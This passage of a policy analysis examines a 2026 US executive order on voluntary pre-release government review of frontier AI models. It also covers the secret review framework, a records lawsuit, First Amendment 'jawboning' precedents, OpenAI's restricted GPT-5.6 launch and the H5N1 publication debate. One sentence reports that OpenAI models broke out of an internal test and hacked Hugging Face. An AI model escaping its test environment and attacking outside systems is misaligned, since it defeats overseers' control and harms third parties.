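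The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate their scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm what they found, and decide which repairs to distribute first. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. A researcher whose model finds a flaw in widely used software can report it there, but neither the clearinghouse nor the voluntary review clearly covers findings that no software patch can fix.

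The clearinghouse appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over access to the administration's rules, quotes a senior official who said at the launch that unless the law is renewed, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". When the group sued in September, the protections were due to expire at the end of that month unless Congress extended them.

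Section 3(c) of the order separates the review from licensing by barring anyone from reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. But section 5(a) expressly preserves any power an agency has under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

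Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that disagreed with the NSA's designation, or thought officials had kept a model too long, could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

### The draft Trump abandoned in May

An earlier, unsigned version of the executive order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump abandoned that version in May. He seems to have decided late, since Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes technology leaders already assembled at the White House for a signing ceremony.

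The reason is less certain. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, credits the Council on Foreign Relations with the explanation that officials feared losing ground to China. That would fit the length of the window, since leading developers release new models every few weeks or months and a rival could overtake a model during a 90-day review.

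Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported in early May that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block their release. The signed order follows that approach. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended it as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

### The framework nobody outside can read

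On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went over it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said there were no plans to publish it. The order doesn't require publication.

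Even the companies involved may be unsure of the wording. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had sent back edits to a draft, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text. Before the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless only some people at these companies had seen the draft.

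Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest description of the contents. The article was published in August and cites unnamed sources who had attended or heard about the meetings. The table compares its description with the order.

| Question | Text of the order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
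| Are open models included? | No distinction between open and closed | No, and nothing restricts open models after release |
| Who reviews them? | NSA director decides the threshold; several agencies design the procedure | Various administration officials, not a single office |
| How will the government protect them? | Confidentiality and security requirements, without details | High-security storage, limited staff access and detailed access logs |
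| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and the government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
| Can a developer appeal? | No enforceable rights | No appeal procedure described |

Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before they become irreversible, since nobody can recall published weights. A practical defence is that Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. That defence is weaker for an American developer, which could submit its weights for testing before publishing them.

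The scope of review could also be broader than expected. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA wanted access to far more than a narrow class of covered models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. One source told Axios that the working definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

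Vague criteria give individual officials more influence, and those officials can be replaced. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Sean Cairncross, who implemented the order as National Cyber Director, is leaving and that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, will succeed him. If a developer relied on Cairncross's explanation of an unpublished rule, Davies may interpret that rule differently.

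Axios's sources also said in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. This gap became pressing after July, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The framework is separate from the voluntary accord on how companies police their own systems, which six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Neither commitment involves officials reviewing a model before its release.

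### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for records. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than the usual 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group filed suit in federal court in Washington against that office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

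Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says that developers' most advanced models should undergo rigorous tests, but that the administration has not explained how it decides which models to approve. In its complaint, the group asks for the procedure and the list of participants, but not the classified benchmark. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of early access cannot find out why.

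The government replied on 30 October and released nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article by a small outlet that summarised the letter, reports that officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority;
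- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid.

Those reasons seem inconsistent with what officials had said earlier. For the framework itself, the government relied partly on the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. But in August, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that officials would not "broadcast" material merely because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document later, or the remark may have covered only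 part of it.

The earliest message is from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was ready, so officials were already clearing partners without finished rules. At about the same time, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government said it withheld the messages partly because the names came from confidential customer lists. A company denied early access therefore has no public list or criteria to compare itself with.

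### What early review can achieve

Officials may find a danger that the developer missed. Company testers work under commercial pressure and may share assumptions with the people who built the model. An outside team may try attacks that nobody at the company considered. The Congressional Research Service says a review could detect vulnerabilities and ways to abuse the model earlier. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review period is too short to identify the risks.

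The timing of the test also affects its value. Axios's sources said in August that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to their public form. Testers would then examine roughly what customers will use, but a serious fault would be harder to correct so close to launch.

Government reviewers may also know things that a company cannot. The NSA might be aware that a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting a certain kind of flaw, or that an important military system is vulnerable to it. An ability that looked minor to the developer could then be an urgent concern. But officials may be unable to explain their warning, in which case the developer cannot check whether the secret evidence supports it. The order permits officials to share the assessment with company staff who hold security clearances, which would help.

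Early access also gives defenders time to repair systems before attackers can use the same model. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, gave it to vetted cybersecurity experts and voluntarily offered the US government early access. Google says early testers found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

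Google could have staged that release without government involvement, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. But officials can help more organizations get access to defensive tools. The order tells CISA to do this for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to include covered models where appropriate. Few AI developers would seek out a rural hospital on their own. Defenders also need time to test patches as well as write them, because patches can cause failures. Hindustan Times reports recent outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies driven by patches for flaws that AI had identified.

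### Delay, secrecy and drift towards licensing

A review of up to 30 days is long in a market where a model may lead for only a few months. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Delay can also reduce safety, since a flaw in hospital software goes unfixed for longer if the model that would have found it is still under review. However, 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can use the time for its own final tests. The delay is easier to justify the more a model would add to what attackers can already do.

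Groups that disagree about how much regulation AI needs object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued in a post reported by Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Its statement *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. Secrecy also hurts competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that other companies will stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

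The White House has responded that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to hide the benchmark but a poor one to hide the procedure. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish who must sit the exam, how long it lasts and how to appeal a mark. The administration could likewise publish its testing procedure and its criteria for choosing trusted partners, even if the partners' names stayed confidential.

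Critics also expect the review to become compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Skadden says the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. The order contains no penalty for refusing, but a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

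Section 3(c) gives developers some protection, because an official who demanded a licence under the order would be contradicting its text, and a developer could say so in public or in court. But the section does not stop officials from using the Commerce Department's export powers, as they had already done with Anthropic. A developer thinking of declining a review, or of releasing a model over an objection, has to consider those powers as well as the order.

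## When a government request is hard to refuse

"Jawboning" is informal government pressure to do what no law requires. The term became common in American politics after 1962, when President Kennedy wanted steel companies to reverse a price rise. No statute let him set the price of steel, but he threatened the companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts, as Lakier (2026) describes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*. The companies complied, but raised their prices again less than a year later.

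An AI developer can legally refuse an informal government request to delay a model, whereas Anthropic had no legal right to refuse when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, how free a developer is to refuse a request depends on what officials could do to it afterwards.

### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company by criticising it in public, warning it about a danger it has missed or asking it to wait. Lakier points out that national security officials have long advised newspapers about the risks of stories they were considering, and that such advice can help a private company decide well. But the First Amendment forbids officials to use threats or promised benefits to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

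Suppose a Commerce official tells a laboratory that hospitals need two weeks to repair a flaw, and asks it to hold back a paper until the repair is done. He is persuading, and the laboratory can judge his reason for itself. If he adds that the laboratory's export licences are due for renewal, he gives it a second reason to comply, unrelated to the hospitals.

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban or seize anything, so it sent distributors notices that listed titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon after each one to ask what the firm had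 done, and the firm returned the listed books to their publishers.

Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court accepted that he could legally refuse, but held that he had not complied voluntarily, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. Some of the listed books were not legally obscene, so the commission had suppressed speech that the state could not have banned.

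The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. The NRA, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that she had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated infractions if it stopped selling NRA-branded policies. She had also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. The justices assumed the NRA's account was true because a lower court had dismissed the case before trial, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024).

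The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, taken as a whole, as a threat of adverse consequences meant to make a private party suppress speech. Oyez, a website that summarises Supreme Court cases, lists four factors that judges consider:

- the official's regulatory authority;
- the language and tone of the communications;
- how the recipient perceived them;
- whether they referred to adverse consequences.

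An official can fail this test without making a credible threat of prosecution. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), an Illinois sheriff urged two credit card companies to stop processing payments for a website that ran sex ads. He cited federal laws he had no power to enforce, and his staff threatened a press conference. The companies denied that he had coerced them, but the appeals court ruled against him anyway. Other courts had required much stronger threats. Lakier reads *Vullo* as rejecting that approach, so that even a failed attempt at coercion breaks the rule. She acknowledges, however, that the justices did not expressly overrule the narrower decisions.

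### Why few of these disputes reach a verdict

*Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, shows how hard it is to get a court to apply the test. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, because they lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

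The platforms had begun removing misinformation under their own rules before many of the official contacts. The plaintiffs could not show that a particular official had caused a particular removal. They also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The Court never decided whether the officials had coerced anyone.

The company that took the government's phone calls has the best evidence of pressure but may have the least reason to sue. The Court noticed this problem in *Bantam Books* and let the publishers sue, because a distributor that loses a few titles is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit. The publishers could point to the commission's notices, which named their books, but a researcher who loses early access to an AI model will rarely have such a document.

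Winning on the law may not bring much compensation either. In 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was unlawful.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing its GPT-5.6 models to the US government about a month before their launch. In early June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models. He also planned to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI therefore wanted the government to test more models but wanted companies to keep the final decision.

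On 24 June Altman told OpenAI staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House office responsible for science policy. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. In a memo the next day, which The Information obtained, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

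The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also phoned Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, describes the call as a warning not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. Axios's source said more mildly that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Neither side has published a record of the call.

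The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to the government's request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. It objected to making the arrangement "the long-term default", saying this would keep the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (Reuters, via TechCentral).

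OpenAI did not consider GPT-5.6 dangerous enough to reach the highest cyber category in its own safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most powerful version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. Since the company had some reason of its own to go slowly, it is harder to tell how much of the delay officials caused.

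It is also unclear how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's announcement mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Altman's memo describes customer-by-customer approval, which sounds stricter. The government's unreleased messages clearing trusted partners, which begin on 25 June, support the memo's account.

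CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch two days later. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing.

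OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. It released the models to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but he did not say what the changes were. If OpenAI fixed a serious weakness, the 13-day delay was probably worthwhile, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman also called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His praise is weak evidence, because OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

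### How the legal factors apply

| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Lutnick's department had just used export controls against Anthropic | The two White House offices that made the request cannot themselves ban a model |
| Language and tone | The reported warning not to proceed without more sign-offs | OpenAI publicly described a request, and the White House spoke of collaboration |
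| Recipient's perception | Altman told staff that the government was approving customers | OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary |
| Adverse consequences | Anthropic's most advanced models were offline when the request came | No published account has an official naming a penalty |

The last factor is the hardest to apply. Rhode Island's commission mentioned prosecution in its notices, and Vullo allegedly offered leniency in return for cooperation. OpenAI had watched Anthropic withdraw two models less than two weeks earlier, so nobody needed to tell it what might happen. A judge could treat that example as an implied threat, especially if Lutnick referred to it on the phone. But if a recent example were enough by itself, any request from the Commerce Department that month would have counted as coercion, even a reasonable one.

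It is also unclear whether the request restricted speech at all. Both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* involved officials who disliked particular books or opinions. In *Vullo*, the Court said that officials may not coerce private parties to "punish or suppress views that the government disfavors" (Reason, *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*). The White House, by contrast, was worried about what people could do with GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this concern as one of cybersecurity rather than content. Government lawyers would argue that officials had asked OpenAI to delay a product, which would be much harder to argue if officials had asked it to withhold a paper.

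The rule against jawboning bars officials from achieving indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. If Commerce could lawfully have put export controls on GPT-5.6, mentioning that power might have been ordinary bargaining. That power depends partly on whether giving foreigners access to a model counts as an export, which lawyers still dispute. But even a broad reading of export law gives Commerce no obvious power to choose among American customers, so officials would find the customer-by-customer approval the hardest part of the arrangement to defend.

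OpenAI could show standing more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* because officials dealt with it directly, but it had little reason to sue over a two-week delay. A customer left off the list would have to prove that the government caused the exclusion, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had been considering a staged release anyway.

### Contracts and other holds on developers

The government buys AI systems as well as regulating them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that refuses one part of the government may worry about losing business with another.

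Anthropic's experience made this worry realistic. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. The Decoder describes the measure as a "supply chain risk" classification. Such a label can keep a company's products out of military systems, including those that other contractors supply, so the company may lose more than the value of its own contract. Anthropic challenged the government, and their legal fight was still going on when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June.

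The original dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not about releasing them. It still affects release decisions because other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses a government request.

The law offers contractors some protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who often criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from such retaliation. The Court did not decide whether this protection extends to companies bidding for new contracts, and an agency can usually give a plausible reason for choosing another bidder.

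Uncertainty about how officials will use their powers can also harm companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared the unexplained use of export controls to a sword hanging over every laboratory, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. He expected it to make companies slow down new models. The uncertainty is worse for a company preparing to sell shares, which has to explain any dispute with Washington to investors. Before the June order, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares.

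A developer that satisfies one group of officials may still face objections from another. According to a person close to Anthropic cited in Dawn's article, the government tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Commerce restricted it three days after the launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that AI companies were confused about who was in charge, since the White House made the request to OpenAI while Commerce had issued the order against Anthropic. If officials grant no permission, as the White House insisted in July, a developer has none to rely on when another agency objects.

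The pressure seems to have continued after GPT-5.6. In mid-July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cyber programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* includes both this report and the official reply that participation was "voluntary".

In December, VandeHei (2026) made a broader claim in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writing for Axios that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. He named no models or sources, and did not say whether officials had issued orders or made requests, or what would have happened to a company that refused. "Several" might refer to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the claim adds little to what was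 already public. If it refers to other models, officials have been stopping releases that the public never heard about, but the article alone is not enough evidence to establish that.

### What refusal might cost

A government contract can decide whether a developer agrees to a request, even if no official mentions the contract. In an invented example, a developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day. Officials ask for a 14-day limited release first, which would reduce that income by 80 per cent. The developer estimates that if it refuses, there is a 25 per cent chance that the government will ban the model for 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted. It also estimates a 25 per cent chance of losing a $500 million government contract.

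| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the limited release | 14 days × $10m × 80% | $112m |
| Refuse, counting only the possible ban | 25% × 18 days × $10m | $45m |
| Refuse, counting the ban and the contract | $45m + 25% × $500m | $170m |

With the contract at stake, refusing costs the developer $58 million more than accepting, so it complies. Without the contract, refusing would be cheaper unless the chance of a ban rose above 62 per cent.

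The decision depends on the size of the contract. At the same risk, a $200 million contract would bring the expected cost of refusal to only $95 million, and the developer would still refuse. It would comply if the contract were worth more than $268 million. A real developer would also have to estimate how many customers would just buy later, how much of the contract was profit, and whether a blacklisting would cost it other business.

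The calculation does not include how dangerous the model is, so the developer reaches the same answer whether the officials have found a serious flaw or misunderstood a test. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from a developer's compliance that it agreed with the government's technical judgment. A developer that believed the danger was real would also count the expected harm as a reason not to release, and might wait even with no contract at stake.

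### Why a company might welcome the request

Companies do not always mind government requests. If a model later helps someone attack a hospital, a developer that followed official advice can share the blame. A developer may also want to slow down but fear that its competitors will not, and a government request to all of them would remove that fear. OpenAI's support for more government testing fits this explanation, as does the large companies' acceptance of the review framework in August (Fortune, 2026).

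A company that gets what it wants has not been coerced in the ordinary sense. OpenAI welcomed the testing but objected to officials approving its customers, so its support for the testing does not show that it wanted the approvals. Before officials called, OpenAI had been prepared to stagger the release, so the request changed its plans mainly by limiting the first group to about 20 companies and giving officials a say over each one.

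The request also did little to bind rivals. A private request to one company places no duty on the others, although Axios took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the government was no longer singling out Anthropic. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 launched. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. A published rule for all American developers would bind more competitors, though it would not reach Moonshot.

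The government may not accept its share of the blame either. The White House insisted that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", which left OpenAI responsible for a launch that officials had helped to shape. A developer that wants the government to share responsibility should ask for the request and its reasons in writing. If officials refuse, the developer will have little evidence to show anyone who later asks why it delayed the release or why it then went ahead.

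## What officials know and what they do not

A government request is only as useful to a developer as the knowledge behind it. To decide whether to release a risky result, somebody has to find out:

- what the result would let people do that they cannot do already;
- who would misuse it;
- how exposed the likely targets are;
- what the public would lose if the developer withheld it.

Officials, developers and outside scientists each know part of what is needed to decide whether AI research should be published. In the earlier hypothetical example, a laboratory has a method that makes a model very good at finding flaws in the control software of power stations.

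The laboratory knows most about what the method does, because it has run the model many times and seen how often it fails. It may not know whether a flaw in the software would let anyone cut off the electricity, since a power station also has manual controls and safety equipment. Outside engineers can judge that better, and outside researchers can compare the method with tools that attackers already have. Officials can help with this only if they have tested the model themselves or employ people who understand power stations.

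Officials usually know the most about who would misuse the method. Intelligence agencies watch foreign hacking groups, and police forces investigate criminal ones. A developer sees some misuse in the requests customers send to its models, but it learns nothing this way about a group that has never used its service. University scientists generally know less than officials or developers.

Nobody has complete information about the systems that might be attacked, so developers have to ask both companies and officials. Each power company knows which software it runs and how quickly it could repair a flaw. CISA, the agency that helps operators of critical infrastructure, can say whether many companies share the same weakness, and only officials know how exposed military systems are.

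The people who would use the published work know best what would be lost by withholding it. They include the power companies, the makers of the control software and scientists who might apply the method elsewhere. Officials and developers can consult some of these people, but they cannot consult a reader who would have had a new idea only after seeing the paper.

### When secret information changes the answer

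*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) argues that scientists and journal editors are poorly placed to assess the dangers of dual-use work. Many of those dangers concern national security, which most scientists have never studied, and assessing them can require classified information. Editors might not defer to people who have that information. In 2005 a US advisory board unanimously approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

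One secret fact can change whether a laboratory should publish, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers make 10 serious attempts on power stations each year, each success costs $500 million, and publishing the laboratory's method would raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points. Publication would add $200 million a year in expected damage (10 × 4% × $500 million). Suppose it would also save power companies $300 million a year by helping them find faults that cause accidental shutdowns, so the laboratory should publish. If an intelligence agency knows that attackers are preparing 30 attempts a year, the added expected damage rises to $600 million and the laboratory should wait.

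If a model anyone can download already finds the same flaws, publishing the method would not improve attackers' chances, so it would add no damage whether they made 10 attempts or 30. An official who counted the attackers correctly but did not know about that model would give the wrong advice. The main objection to letting officials decide alone is that secret information about attackers is of little use to someone who cannot judge the result itself.

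Evans and colleagues accept that governments may sometimes have to censor dangerous research. But they object to letting an agency censor research based only on its own assessment of costs and benefits, without outside oversight, because repressive governments routinely defend censorship by citing the dangers of speech.

The official who objects may not have seen the secret information either. US intelligence agencies each hold their own secrets and do not always share them. Japan Today's *Top U.S. spy agencies feud over turf, mission* reports that the CIA stopped contributing to some assessments by the office that coordinates American intelligence, after more than a year of disputes over access. An official at the Commerce Department could have even less access to the evidence.

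### The bird flu papers

The best documented test of these arguments comes from biology. H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. Evans and colleagues put the number of recorded human cases by 2016 at 854, with a fatality rate of 52 per cent. Scientists disagree about how deadly it is. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the virologist Peter Palese thought the official rate too high, because doctors count the severe cases that reach hospital and miss people without symptoms. Other researchers replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30 and 80 per cent.

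In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin worked with a less virulent hybrid virus and submitted to *Nature*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

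The journals asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to publish. The board advises the US government and cannot stop a paper from being published. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a board of 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and 15 non-voting federal agencies. The board therefore combined scientific and security expertise better than most government offices do.

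In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board's members thought the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse. They wanted people with a legitimate need, such as public health officials, to receive the full papers privately.

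The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then both authors had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) also lists new, non-public epidemiological information and a classified security briefing among the material its members received. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

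One clarification, according to the editor of *Science*, was that Fouchier's virus had killed ferrets only when researchers put extremely high doses into their windpipes, not when the animals caught it through the air (quoted in CIDRAP News, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012). Fouchier's own description of his work had encouraged the alarm, so the board may have begun with an exaggerated idea of how dangerous the virus was.

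The clarification did not persuade everyone. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain and that his paper would directly help someone misuse it. The majority also expected knowledge of the mutations to improve the monitoring of wild viruses, while the minority feared it would distract monitoring teams from mutations that mattered more in nature.

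Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who had voted against Fouchier's paper, then accused the organisers of steering the result. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his letter to the NIH, which leaked in April. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes the point-by-point reply from Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible.

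| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda and speakers were chosen to produce a vote for publication | The agenda aimed only at a rigorous discussion, and Osterholm had not commented on the draft |
| Officials wanted the board to reverse its earlier advice | The board was judging revised papers, not the originals |
| Nobody without a stake assessed whether less skilled people could repeat the work | Board members were themselves impartial experts and discussed this at length |
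| Nobody from frontline virus surveillance spoke | A US agriculture official and a senior World Health Organization official represented the field |
| The classified briefing was "useless" and ignored careless scientists and eco-terrorists | Several agencies gave the briefing, and many members found it "thorough and helpful" |

Both correspondents had a stake in the dispute. Patterson was defending a meeting that her own agency had planned, and Osterholm had lost the vote. His research centre also publishes CIDRAP News. Outsiders can check the scientific dispute against the papers, which both journals published later that year, but they cannot check the briefing. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* gives some support to Osterholm's view of the benefits. It cites an analysis in *Nature* suggesting that surveillance programmes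 would need other help before they could use such data.

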